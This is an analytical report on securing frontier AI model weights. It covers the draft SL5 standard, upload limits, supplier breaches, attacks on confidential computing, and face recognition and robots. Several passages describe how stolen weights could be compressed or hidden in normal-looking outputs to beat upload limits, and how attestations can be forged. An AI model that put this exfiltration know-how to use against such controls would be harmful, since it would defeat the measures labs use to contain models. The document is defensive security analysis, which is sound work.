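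However, the baseline comes with assumptions that are easy to miss. For example, SP 800-53 tells an organisation to install security updates within a period it sets, which works well if restarting a machine causes little disruption. A training run may occupy thousands of machines for months, and an update that needs a restart interrupts all of them. If an overlay copied the rule unchanged, the lab would either have to stop the run repeatedly or be tempted to set a very long period. A drafter who started with the cluster would probably ask first how to update machines in groups, or how to isolate those that have to wait.

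To choose a baseline under the US government's scheme, an organisation must also rate how much harm a system failure would do to its own operations, its assets and individuals. A stolen model might mostly harm people who have never dealt with the lab, so an overlay would have to change how labs make that rating, as well as the controls that follow from it.

An overlay can fix these problems by adding whatever its baseline lacks. But drafters have to know what is missing, and that is easy to overlook because a long list of familiar controls can make a document look complete. Thiergart and colleagues put their requirements for building construction in a separate chapter because SP 800-53 had no direct equivalent. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* suggests that NIST work with other parts of the US government to develop a dedicated standard for AI data centres.

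Guo and Tomlinson start between the two, with NIST's existing overlay for supercomputers, which resemble training clusters far more than office networks do. They list how AI data centres differ from supercomputers before proposing any rules. Supercomputers mainly serve scientists, for example, while an AI data centre may also answer requests from the public, so its entry points face many more attackers. A list like this shows which assumptions come from the original document. Drafters of an overlay for frontier labs could write one for SP 800-53 before choosing any controls.

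## Weighing the strictest controls against research and service

Some controls mainly cost a lab money, but those meant to stop the strongest states would also change how its researchers work and what it can sell, as the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* shows. Thiergart and five colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that started in March 2025. A technical group of about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier labs, contributed, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists chip providers and data-centre operators among the participants. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of information security and Anthropic's deputy head, though the people named there don't necessarily endorse the whole text. Version 0.1 came out in March 2026, and the online copy, which Thiergart and colleagues updated in June,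 is still that first version.

The strictest controls are designed to stop RAND's SL5 attacker, a state operation with about 1,000 people and a budget of up to $1 billion. Its members know techniques years ahead of anything public, and they can use access their state has built up over decades.

The task force wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but doesn't ask them to adopt it now. The draft therefore covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and a vetted workforce. It is mainly meant for a lab whose models are close to doing AI research without people. The task force expects such a model to earn more as a researcher inside the company than as a product, so it is willing to give up a good deal of service to the public to protect the model.

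### What the draft requires

The outermost protection is an air gap, which means the lab trains and uses its most sensitive models on a separate network with no connection to the outside world. The network can cover several sites, even an office in San Francisco, over encrypted links. Each link passes through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Everything from outside, including new training data, first goes to a physically separate staging area, where software screens it for poisoned or malicious content and people review what the software flags.

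Inside that network, the weights sit in "Weight Enclaves", smaller networks that contain the machines for training, running and studying the protected models, and as little else as possible. Staff elsewhere on the network can send requests to a model and get answers, but they can't open its files. Each enclave must be within one facility, and enclaves may not connect directly to each other.

In an enclave, the accelerators run only programs that have passed tests and received a digital signature. This stops an intruder from installing a copying program, but they may still be able to misuse signed programs. Operations that are harmless separately can leak data if someone runs them in the right order. Thiergart and colleagues write that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this, though they point to two approaches that might.

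Hardware at the edge of each enclave also limits how fast data can leave, regardless of what the software inside does. Even an intruder who defeated every other control undetected could only copy the weights out slowly.

Computers give off faint electromagnetic signals that a skilled spy can pick up and interpret. The draft therefore borrows US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms where they handle secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier against sound and radio waves, and the rooms can't have windows unless a safety code requires them. Staff can't use wireless devices or make video calls inside. The racks that hold protected models have their own shielding, which weakens signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

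Two people must approve operations on the weights, and at least one must belong to the most heavily vetted of five staff groups. Two authorised people must also be present in the shielded areas at all times. Thiergart and colleagues consider two-person approval especially important because private vetting has limits.

### How long a stolen copy takes to leave

The draft gives no figure for the limit on outgoing data, so these numbers are only illustrative. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Sending out a full copy would take about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and about 185 days at 1 megabit per second. The lower limit would give the lab half a year to notice a theft that could otherwise be over before anyone had looked into an alarm.

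A lab can choose the slow connection only if its own services don't need more capacity. A service that produces a million tokens (word fragments) per second, at four bytes each, sends out 4 megabytes, or 32 megabits, every second. The lab can't set the limit below that rate without restricting the service, and 2 terabytes can leave at that rate in about six days.

Large services send out even more. Rinberg (2026) estimates in *text compression can help secure model weights* that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size, so a limit on outgoing data alone would delay a thief by about one day. Both figures are rough guesses. Commenters on the post suggested 1 to 10 terabytes for each, but the conclusion stays much the same.

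A thief who used the whole connection would have to replace every customer's answer with pieces of the model, and customers would complain within minutes. Ryan Greenblatt made this point in February 2024 in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an early detailed case for such limits. To stay hidden, the thief would have to disguise the stolen data inside normal-looking answers, which leaves room for only a little in each. If stolen data made up 1% of the traffic, the theft would take about 19 months instead of six days.

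Compression makes a model's weights easier to steal because there is less data to move. Labs already shrink models so that they run faster, but they stop when the smaller version becomes slow or awkward to use. A thief can compress the weights further, because the file doesn't have to be usable during the theft and more training can repair the damage afterwards. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes shrinking a small model about 16-fold and restoring most of its ability with a tiny fraction of the original training data. The paper suggests that 100-fold compression may be possible for larger models, but this figure is much less certain because it comes from measuring how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. Neither experiment involved a frontier model.

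| Outgoing rate available to the thief | Full copy (2 terabytes) | Copy shrunk 16-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| 32 megabits per second (the whole service above) | 6 days | 9 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 12 days |
| 0.32 megabits per second (1% of the service) | 19 months | 36 days |

The lab can also compress the model's output. In Greenblatt's scheme, an inner data centre holds the valuable model and an outer one holds a weaker model whose theft the lab could tolerate. The weaker model predicts what the valuable one will write, so the inner data centre has to send only enough information to correct the predictions. Rinberg reports that this kind of method reduced real chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their original size. In the example above, the lab could then lower its limit from 32 to about 3 megabits per second,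 and stealing a full copy would take 58 days instead of six. If the thief also compressed the weights 16-fold, the time would fall to less than four days.

Rinberg and his co-authors also tested a more extreme method, in which a small model drafts an answer and then asks a large one ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits have to leave the protected side. On easier problem sets, the small model corrected between 23% and 72% of the answers that it had got wrong but the large model could get right. That is impressive for ten bits, but a paying customer would not accept a service that works only some of the time.

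A lab could also check its answers for hidden data. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) developed a test of whether a model could have produced the answer a server sent out. The test has to allow for small random differences between runs of the same model. They report strong protection at little extra cost, on models of 3 to 30 billion weights.

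Greenblatt, who says he isn't a security expert, estimated about a 25% chance that limits could cheaply force a thief to break into the building, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. He was optimistic partly because he expected a lab's best model to generate roughly as many tokens over its life as it has weights. A trillion-weight model generating a million tokens per second would pass that point in 12 days. His expectation is much more realistic for a model that a lab reserves for a few internal uses than for one it sells to the public.

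The draft has the same weakness. Thiergart and colleagues state that their limit assumes the model is much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary, and that a lab needs other controls if it isn't. They suggest discarding the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. The model could also write only a high-level plan for an experiment and let a less capable model outside carry it out.

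### Training at more than one site

When several sites train one model together, they have to combine their corrections to the weights. With a two-byte correction for each of a trillion weights, every exchange involves another 2 terabytes, which would take 185 days to send over the 1-megabit connection. Even if engineers shrank the corrections a thousandfold, each exchange would take more than four hours, and ordinary training needs one at every step.

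The draft allows larger transfers on encrypted drives. A van that delivers 2 terabytes after a five-hour journey moves about 890 megabits per second on average, much more than the cable. But the sites would have to wait for each delivery. Thiergart and colleagues mention one speculative way around this for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Each site would train separately for a day before the drives were sent. The researchers don't know whether this would work, and accept that training across sites may be infeasible under their rules.

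A lab that wanted SL5 protection for its largest training run might have to find enough land and electricity for all of it in one place. This would be a serious restriction, because labs have started to link distant data centres for single runs.

### A researcher's working day

A researcher studying why a model makes a certain mistake usually tries something, looks at the result and tries something else. The draft bans interactive coding in the enclaves, so she would have to write each new program elsewhere, then wait for someone to test and sign it. The draft doesn't specify how long approval should take. If each approval took a day, ten attempts would take two working weeks instead of perhaps an afternoon.

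Work that doesn't need the weights is easier. Researchers can run quick experiments on the rest of the air-gapped network, and they can run AI-written code there in confined machines without a full human review. But they still have no internet connection while working there, and they must leave their phones outside.

The escort rule may be the hardest to live with. People can use the air-gapped network only inside shielded areas, and only the most heavily vetted staff, a group that includes those who look after the weights, may enter these areas without an escort. Read literally, the draft means a lab must either put all its researchers through the strictest vetting or assign them escorts all day. A later version may well relax this, since the draft elsewhere describes the top group as a small set of specialised roles.

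Thiergart (2025), the draft's lead author, warned about several of these drawbacks in *Security*, a talk given ten months before the draft. She thought the extreme separation of information common in US government programmes would reduce productivity too much to be practical. She also said it would be extremely hard to get engineers to move to data centres in the desert, because none of them want to. The draft lets city offices join the network, which avoids the need to move as long as the lab can turn part of an office building into a shielded, windowless room.

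### Selling access to the model

The public can't reach any part of the air-gapped network, so a lab couldn't offer customers a model kept there. In her talk, Thiergart had listed running models for users under SL5 as an open problem. The draft allows a lab to run models under SL5 only for internal use. A profile of a task force researcher on the website of MATS, a research training programme, also describes the goal as SL5 for labs' "core internal operations".

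Each lab decides which of its models are capable enough to need SL5 protection, so it could still sell weaker models from ordinary data centres. Those sales would preserve its income, but the lab would also have a reason to set the capability threshold just above its next planned release. A regulator who wanted to rely on the standard would have to set the threshold independently.

A lab that needs to serve its best model to the public would have to accept security below SL5. It could still use enclaves, signed code and a limit on outgoing data. Splitting the service among ten enclaves would let it set a tenth of the limit on each, so stealing a copy from any one would take ten times as long. But if all ten run the same software, an attacker who can break into one can probably break into the others and take a different tenth of the model from each.

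### What the drafters have left open

Thiergart and colleagues describe uncertainties that could change the design. They don't know whether private vetting can ever be good enough, or whether the government would have to take part. They also doubt that anyone can reliably detect data poisoned by a sophisticated attacker, and say today's best methods can't. The air gap is therefore weak wherever the lab brings in new data, which it must do to train frontier models.

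It is still unclear whether several encryption devices in a row could keep a state out of long-distance links. If they could, the drafters might allow faster connections between enclaves, which would make training across sites practical again. Otherwise, data would still have to move between sites by van.

An appendix lists smaller questions, some of which affect construction. The drafters haven't decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or how much shielding the racks need. They don't know whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. The draft also lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, though a government would normally inspect a facility of this kind itself. The drafters ask how much assurance the company's certification gives.

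### Whether to start now

The best argument for starting now is that a lab can't buy most of these protections quickly. Chip makers have to add security features before a design goes to the factory, so a lab that asks for them after a chip goes on sale must wait for a later generation. Builders have to install shielding during construction. Even ordinary AI data centres face long waits. IFP's *special compute zones* notes that permits for new power plants and transmission lines can take years, and that the largest maker of gas turbines has reportedly sold out beyond 2030. A lab that waited until its model could automate research would have to run that model for years in buildings that couldn't protect it.

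The reviews that Faisal describes put OpenAI and Anthropic at least two levels short of the goal. In an essay on a national effort to reach SL5, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, argues that developing the tools doesn't slow AI progress, because a lab can leave them unused until it needs them. IFP proposes small pilot sites that would run models but not train them from scratch. Engineers could use the sites to find design problems before anyone built at full scale. The sites could also house a model in an emergency, if its developers discovered how dangerous it was only after training it.

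IFP proposes that the government own full-scale SL5 facilities, which it estimates would need "tens of billions" of dollars. It doesn't break the figure down, and some of the money may be for chips and electricity that labs would buy anyway, in which case the security itself would cost less. Money is probably not the main obstacle for the largest labs, whose data-centre plans already run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

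Slower research is a stronger objection. IFP accepts that a company puts itself at a disadvantage if it invests heavily in security while its competitors don't. If the careful lab fell behind, a less careful lab would have the most capable model, and a foreign state could steal that model instead. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the draft's rules would slow research, so a lab's managers can't weigh the delay against the risk.

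The benefit is uncertain too, because no lab has yet operated at SL5. The limit on outgoing data does little to protect ideas. A megabyte of training code can leave an enclave in eight seconds at 1 megabit per second, although a thief would still have to get it across the air gap.

Some people doubt that keeping the weights secret will matter for long, since Chinese labs may soon have models just as good. Thiergart answers that sabotage would then become the greater danger. If AI models were doing most of the research, progress might be so fast that a lab delayed by a few weeks could never catch up, which would give rivals a strong reason to sabotage it. She admits that nobody knows how long the delay would have to be. If research speeds up more gradually, a sabotaged lab could recover, and the case for SL5 would again depend mostly on the risk of theft.

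Preparing for SL5 is easier to justify than adopting it today. A lab with shielded buildings and suitable chips can put off the air gap until a model needs it, while a lab without them can't get them in six months. But some preparations are risky while the design is unsettled, because a company that builds an enclave as a locked room may learn two years later that it needed a separate building. Asking chip makers for security features is less risky, since the draft is fairly definite about which ones are needed. According to MATS, the task force's team is now building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier labs, which could show how long researchers wait for a signature.

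## Extending the requirements to suppliers

Many of the people who can access a lab's assets work for other companies, and much of the code on its machines comes from programmers unknown to its staff. Whoever drafts a standard therefore has to decide whether it covers only the lab or also the businesses and volunteers the lab depends on.

### What each supplier can reach

| Supplier | Access it has | What the lab can inspect |
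|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Design the hardware that holds the weights in use | A sample of finished chips, rarely the design or the factory |
| Server and firmware makers | Write software that runs beneath the operating system | Signatures and behaviour of updates, seldom the source code |
| Data-centre operators | Can touch the machines | The building, if the lease allows visits |
| Cloud providers | Control the machines and the software that divides them among customers | Mostly audit reports and the lab's own logs |
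| Authors of open-source packages | Their code runs with the permissions of any program that includes it | All of the code, though there is too much to read |
| Model and dataset hubs | Supply files for training and testing, which someone may have poisoned | The files, but not always who made them |
| Data-labelling firms | See training tasks and sometimes unreleased models | What the contract allows |
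| Analytics vendors | Receive details about customers | What the lab sends them |
| Identity vendors | Run the system that decides who may log in | Mostly audit reports |
| Outside evaluators | Use unreleased models and see test results | Activity on accounts the lab provides |

A lab often lacks either a contract with a supplier or a way to inspect its work. Anyone can read the code of an open-source package, but its developers may have no contract with the lab. A chip maker has a contract, but the lab can't watch it design or manufacture the chip. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that accelerators, network cards and switches come with their own firmware, so a lab has to trust many pieces of software that it didn't choose separately.

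### Supplier breaches that reached frontier labs

On 9 November 2025 Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used on its developer website, discovered that an attacker had copied some of its data. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account numbers, but no passwords or conversations. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November, 16 days after the discovery, and OpenAI told the public the next day.

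A contract could have required Mixpanel to give OpenAI a copy of the stolen data within three days, so that OpenAI could warn its customers sooner about fraudulent emails. But a deadline wouldn't have prevented the theft. Counting clicks doesn't require names, so OpenAI could have made the data much less useful to a thief by identifying each customer to Mixpanel only by a random number. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and said it was raising its security requirements for all vendors.

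The LiteLLM attack passed through more companies. LiteLLM is a free package that lets programs use AI models from many providers. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two altered versions on PyPI, a public library of code. These versions looked for passwords and keys on any computer that installed them, and sent what they found to the attackers. PyPI blocked the altered versions after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

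The attackers got in through Trivy, a security tool that LiteLLM's build machines used to look for flaws. These machines turn source code into a finished release. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that LiteLLM hadn't "pinned" Trivy, meaning it hadn't told the machines to accept only one particular version. When an altered version arrived, the machines ran it. All the steps of the build shared one environment, so the altered Trivy could read the long-lived passwords for publishing LiteLLM.

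One victim was Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) states that an intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data about its experts. The altered package was available for less than an hour, but the stolen keys remained useful for days. Mercor sent its final notices to the affected experts in late June.

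It is unclear how much data the labs lost. Nolan reports that Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, including source code, and that unconfirmed reports mentioned customers' datasets and secret projects. Mercor (2026) found that the impact on customer information was "very limited", because many customers have the work done on their own platforms. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, citing WIRED, reports that Meta paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI continued its projects and investigated whether its training data had leaked. Mercor wrote that by June all frontier labs had increased their work with it. If that is right, the breach did Mercor little commercial harm, and drafters can't rely on lost business to make suppliers careful.

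For a lab, Mercor was a direct supplier, LiteLLM was a supplier's supplier, and Trivy was one step further away. A lab could have questioned Mercor thoroughly without hearing of Trivy. Pinning software to a specific version would have helped both LiteLLM, which could have pinned Trivy, and LiteLLM's users, who were safe if they had pinned an older version of it. A rule to wait a day before installing any new version would also have worked, since PyPI blocked the altered versions of LiteLLM within the hour. The labs could limit their losses by keeping the work on their own platforms, so that less could be stolen from Mercor.

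A week later the same weakness affected OpenAI directly. On 31 March an automated process that OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications downloaded an altered version of Axios, another popular package. The process had access to the certificate that identifies an application as OpenAI's, which a thief could use to try to pass off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the malware probably didn't obtain the certificate, but the company replaced it anyway. It blamed a process that wasn't tied to a fixed version and had no waiting period for new packages.

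OpenAI then sped up its rollout of waiting periods and other controls. In May, attackers put malware in packages from a project called TanStack, and two OpenAI employees' computers downloaded it before they had received the new settings. The malware stole a few credentials from code repositories the two employees could open, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). Those repositories also held signing certificates, so OpenAI had to replace them again. OpenAI found no sign that the attackers had reached customer data or its intellectual property.

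OpenAI knew in April which control it needed, but some of its computers still lacked it in May. A standard should therefore set a date by which a control must cover every machine. Otherwise, a lab could comply for years just by having a plan. The standard also has to allow exceptions to the waiting period before installing new software versions, because fixes for serious flaws also arrive as new versions.

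### A malicious release with a valid signature

After the March attack, LiteLLM separated the steps of its build process and began signing some of its releases so users could check where they came from. On 21 October 2026, attackers published another altered version, this time through LiteLLM's own release system, which built and signed it.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a key that LiteLLM accidentally made public in May. Staff noticed and removed the file containing the key, but never cancelled the key itself. In October an attacker used it to enter an experimental system in which AI agents proposed changes to code. The system held a login token (a digital pass that works without a password) for the account that owned all of LiteLLM's code. The attacker used that token to steal two engineers' tokens.

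Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it. LiteLLM noticed about 80 minutes after publication.

As with signed training data, a valid signature couldn't show that the contents were clean, because LiteLLM's own system had produced and signed them. Two-person approval also failed, because the system counted tokens rather than people. A lab that uses two-person approval for copying weights could have the same problem. A stricter rule would require each approver to use a separate physical device and prevent either from changing the rule alone.

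### Confidential computing and its limits

A lab can encrypt its weights in storage and in transit over a network, but an accelerator has to decrypt them to use them. On a rented machine, the cloud company's hypervisor, the software that divides the machine among customers, could normally read the decrypted weights from memory.

Confidential computing is supposed to prevent this. The processor encrypts the lab's memory and blocks the hypervisor from reading it. The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed report that identifies the hardware and the software it has loaded. The lab checks this report before sending the key that decrypts the weights. If this works, the lab no longer has to trust the cloud company's administrators or the other customers on the machine.

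Thiergart and colleagues note that on Blackwell, a recent generation of NVIDIA accelerators, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area in the server's main processor. An attack on the main processor may therefore expose the accelerator too. Commercial products are also not designed to stop physical attacks. This is a serious gap for labs because technicians from other companies open these servers to replace broken parts.

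*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated what such a technician could do. The researchers built a small, cheap circuit board that sits between a server and its memory and takes minutes to install. The board makes the memory ignore selected updates, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the old data still decrypts correctly. On servers with Intel's version of confidential computing, the researchers used this to forge attestations. A lab that trusted a forged attestation could send its key to a machine under an attacker's control.

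*Mior*, also from September, describes an attack that is in one way more worrying because it requires no physical access. Someone who controls the hypervisor on an AMD server can redirect signals inside the processor so that the chip never properly sets up its memory protections, although its start-up checks still pass. According to *Mior* (2026), the attacker can then read and change protected memory or forge attestations. Confidential computing is meant to guard against malicious hypervisors, so a manufacturer can't dismiss this attack as out of scope.

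An attacker can also mislead a lab without breaking a chip. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that rely on attestation. A user could check a genuine server's attestation report and then unknowingly send data to a compromised server. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this.

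Some attacks on graphics hardware are not relevant to frontier labs. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) describes an attack that bypasses a graphics card's memory error correction and takes full control of the host computer. The attack works on workstation cards, but the most powerful data-centre accelerators use a different kind of memory.

Confidential computing is still worth having as one layer of defence. A dishonest cloud administrator who might otherwise copy the weights with ordinary tools would need an advanced attack or a tampered server. This should help against many of the attackers at SL3, but it gives much less assurance at SL4 and SL5, because a state can reproduce published research and recruit a technician. A standard that relies on confidential computing should also control who may open the servers.

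### Tying weights to approved machines

Some customers, including governments, want to run a frontier model on machines they control, which requires the lab to let the weights leave its own servers. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, has proposed a way to do this called the Weight Custody Manifest. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it works. The weights travel encrypted, along with conditions that the lab has signed. The customer's machine requests a one-time challenge from a separate program, the key broker, and returns an attestation that includes it. The broker releases the decryption key only if the attestation is genuine, recent and in line with the conditions, and only that machine can use the released key.

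The public demonstration runs both the broker's and the customer's side in one ordinary program, with invented attestations and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on the accelerator. Passing them shows that the code's logic is sound, but not that the scheme works on real chips. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 accelerator and on AMD and Intel servers.

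Pogorelec points out that even on real hardware, the broker can't distinguish an authorised signing key from one an attacker has extracted from a chip. It would probably also accept a forged attestation of the kind DDRop produces. OPAQUE calls the manifest an open standard, but it is one company's preview, not a consensus standard. A drafter could reasonably require a lab to try such a scheme in a pilot, but not to depend on it.

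### Why labs have little power over hardware makers

OpenAI could stop using Mixpanel quickly because plenty of companies analyse website traffic. Its main chip supplier couldn't be replaced as quickly, because few companies make accelerators that can train a frontier model, and a lab that switches to another make has to adapt much of its software. The Foundation for American Innovation concludes that buyers can demand less because there are so few vendors. A chip maker that can sell everything it produces has little reason to let a customer's auditors examine its designs.

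Long chip design times make this worse. A lab that finds a weakness on delivery can refuse the chips, but it may then have nothing to train on until a later generation arrives.

A requirement to examine chip designs would be easier for Google DeepMind to meet than for most of its competitors, because Google designs its own accelerators. Labs that buy or rent their chips from others would find it harder to have them inspected. Anthropic, which uses some Google chips, might even need Google's permission to comply.

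More practically, Thiergart and colleagues ask labs to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests should confirm that the host computer can't read the accelerator's memory, that attestations are valid, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. They would reveal a feature that doesn't work, but probably not a backdoor that a skilled attacker had hidden in the design, since a chip with such a backdoor would pass the same tests.

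### Inventories, audits, contracts and second sources

A component inventory lists every piece of software or hardware in a system, with its version and maker. It helps a lab find out quickly whether it has an affected component, though it doesn't stop an attack. In March, some people had LiteLLM on their computers only because another package had installed it. LiteLLM published scripts that search past build records for the altered versions. Users with a complete inventory could have checked it for those versions instead. But the inventory has to record what each machine actually installed, because a list from the previous week would have missed a version that existed for 40 minutes.

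Audits of suppliers can also go out of date. An auditor who visited LiteLLM in September 2026 might have praised the approval device in the office, but the company stopped requiring it in the week of the October attack. Audits can also miss systems outside their scope. After March, LiteLLM hired outside specialists to review its application and the improvements to its build process, but the October attacker got in through an experimental tool for AI agents. A standard could require suppliers that can reach model weights to give prompt notice whenever they weaken an important control, as well as undergo a yearly audit.

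Contracts can extend requirements down the supply chain. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to make their suppliers impose the same security terms on subcontractors, and to look into suppliers up to three steps away. In the Mercor case, that would have included Trivy. But this only works if there is a contract at every step, and anyone can download a free package without signing one. A lab can sometimes help a package's maintainers find and fix flaws instead. According to LiteLLM, the security company Trail of Bits recently looked for flaws in its software and proposed fixes under a programme run with OpenAI. Such help may do more good than a questionnaire, though no lab could provide it for every package it uses.

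A second source is another supplier of the same thing. It protects availability, because the lab can keep working if one supplier fails. But it can make theft easier. If a lab keeps its weights with two cloud companies, a thief can choose the weaker one. Two suppliers improve secrecy only when an attacker has to defeat both, as with the paired encryption devices in the draft SL5 standard. A rule that only requires "diverse suppliers" doesn't distinguish between these arrangements, so drafters should specify which one is required.

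### How far the requirements should reach

Under a standard that covered only a lab's own systems, OpenAI would have had to answer for the Axios and TanStack incidents, but no lab would have had to answer for Mixpanel or Mercor. Such a standard would miss some of the most common ways attackers get in. Extending it to every supplier would require the lab to vouch for the people who write each package it uses, and for the tools those people use. The campaign that included TanStack affected more than 170 packages, by LiteLLM's count. No auditor could check so many suppliers, and a lab that agreed to the requirement would probably be in breach of it from the start.

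A standard could sort suppliers by what they can access. For suppliers that can't access the model weights or sensitive research, it would bind only the lab, which would have to share as little data as possible, use fixed versions of its software packages and plan for the supplier to fail. Suppliers that can read unencrypted weights, or change the code that handles them, would have to meet the standard themselves. These are mainly chip and firmware makers, cloud companies and data-centre operators, along with developers of any packages that run alongside the weights. A lab can reduce the number of suppliers in this group by running less software alongside the weights.

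An auditor could handle a list of that length, but it includes the companies a lab has the least power over. Thiergart and colleagues accept this in their rule on diverse suppliers, which applies "where feasible" and calls for other protections where the market offers too little choice. This is realistic, but a lab could call almost any inconvenient demand infeasible. The standard could make such claims easier to check by requiring the lab to record what it asked for, which supplier refused, and what it did instead. If several labs recorded the same refusal from the same chip maker, a regulator could raise it with that company directly.

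## Adapting the requirements to face recognition and robots

Frontier labs are also suppliers, and some of their customers now use their models to control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports that general-purpose language models can steer a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid through household and factory tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It fitted a part onto a cart every time, but all the models together placed only five dishes in a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second at robot control, ahead of any model designed only for robots.

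Labs also sell models made for robots. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 to its robot partners in November. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid running Google's models picked out car parts with a 96% success rate. However, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 notes that Google didn't disclose the number of attempts (*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026).

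Labs can use face recognition to check customer accounts. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company asks some users for a government identity document and may ask for a live selfie. An outside vendor, Persona, collects and holds the images. Users Anthropic suspects are under 18 can have another vendor, Yoti, estimate their age from a selfie, according to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*. Many employers also use face recognition to let staff through doors, and a lab could do the same at a data centre.

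A standard that covers only weights on a lab's own servers would leave out customers' robots and the selfies used for face recognition. But an intruder who altered a model on those servers could still change how a customer's robot moves.

### Why a stolen face stays stolen

A face-recognition system usually compares templates rather than photographs. A template is a list of numbers that a neural network calculates from a picture of a face, and two pictures of the same person should give similar lists. At a door, the system makes a new template from the camera image and opens the door if the new template is close enough to the stored one.

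Templates are harder to protect than passwords because the match is only approximate. A website can store a scrambled version of a password that is useless for anything except checking an exact match. Two pictures of the same face never give exactly the same numbers, so a system that used ordinary scrambling would reject everyone. Specialised methods can mix a template with a secret value and issue a new version after a theft. ISO/IEC 24745, an international standard on protecting biometric data, covers this kind of renewal. Renewal helps much less if the thief has the photographs, because anyone can use them to calculate new templates for any system.

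When pictures collected for face recognition are stolen, the people in them can't change their faces. In 2019, hackers obtained about 184,000 pictures of travellers from a US Customs and Border Protection test of face recognition at a border crossing. A subcontractor, Perceptics, had copied the pictures to its own network without permission, and the hackers broke in there. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that at least 19 of the pictures ended up on the dark web.

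A rule that counted only the data on a lab's own machines would miss a similar theft. Anthropic doesn't store the identity pictures, but its staff can view verification records through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. A thief with the right Anthropic login might see them too. The rule would have to cover that access as well as the vendor's storage.

Most people's faces are already in public photographs, so a face can't work as a secret the way a password does. The system also has to check that a live person is in front of the camera.

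### Photographs and injected video

In a presentation attack, an attacker holds a photograph, a screen or a mask in front of the camera. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a picture or video into the software. ID Tech's *New Standard Introduced for Assessing Biometric Injection Attacks* lists as common tools virtual cameras and programs that imitate a smartphone, and reports that many identity vendors have seen injection attacks increase.

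Injection is a particular problem for remote selfies because the attacker controls the phone. The camera at an office gate is fixed to the wall, so masks and photographs are probably the greater concern there.

Presentation and injection attacks have separate tests. ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the established standard for testing defences against presentation attacks, and the European technical specification CEN/TS 18099 covers injection. The specification leaves presentation attacks to the ISO standard, as BSI's *Biometric data injection attack detection* shows, and excludes any evaluation of how well a system implements its cryptography. A diagram in *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025) marks nine points where someone can interfere with a face-recognition system, from the camera to the final decision. Presentation and injection are only two of them. A vendor could pass both tests and still leave its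 stored templates unprotected, so a requirement to buy "tested" face recognition needs to name the test and add rules for storage.

The injection specification is also provisional. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024) is initially valid for three years. An international version, ISO/IEC 25456, was still a working draft in June 2026. Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* reports that ISO had to set up a joint group from its biometrics and information security committees, which approach the problem differently.

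### When the customer holds the machine

A robot can send its camera images to a lab's servers and wait for instructions, in which case the weights stay with the lab. But some robots have to react too quickly for this, and others work where there is no connection. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* describes a model that runs on the robot and can adapt to a new type of robot with fewer than 200 examples.

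That is useful for customers, but it defeats several controls that protect weights in a data centre. A limit on outgoing data is pointless if the thief can remove the drive. Encryption tied to the robot's chip would help, though the owner can attack the hardware for months without anyone noticing. A stolen copy may also be easy to adapt to another robot with the same few examples.

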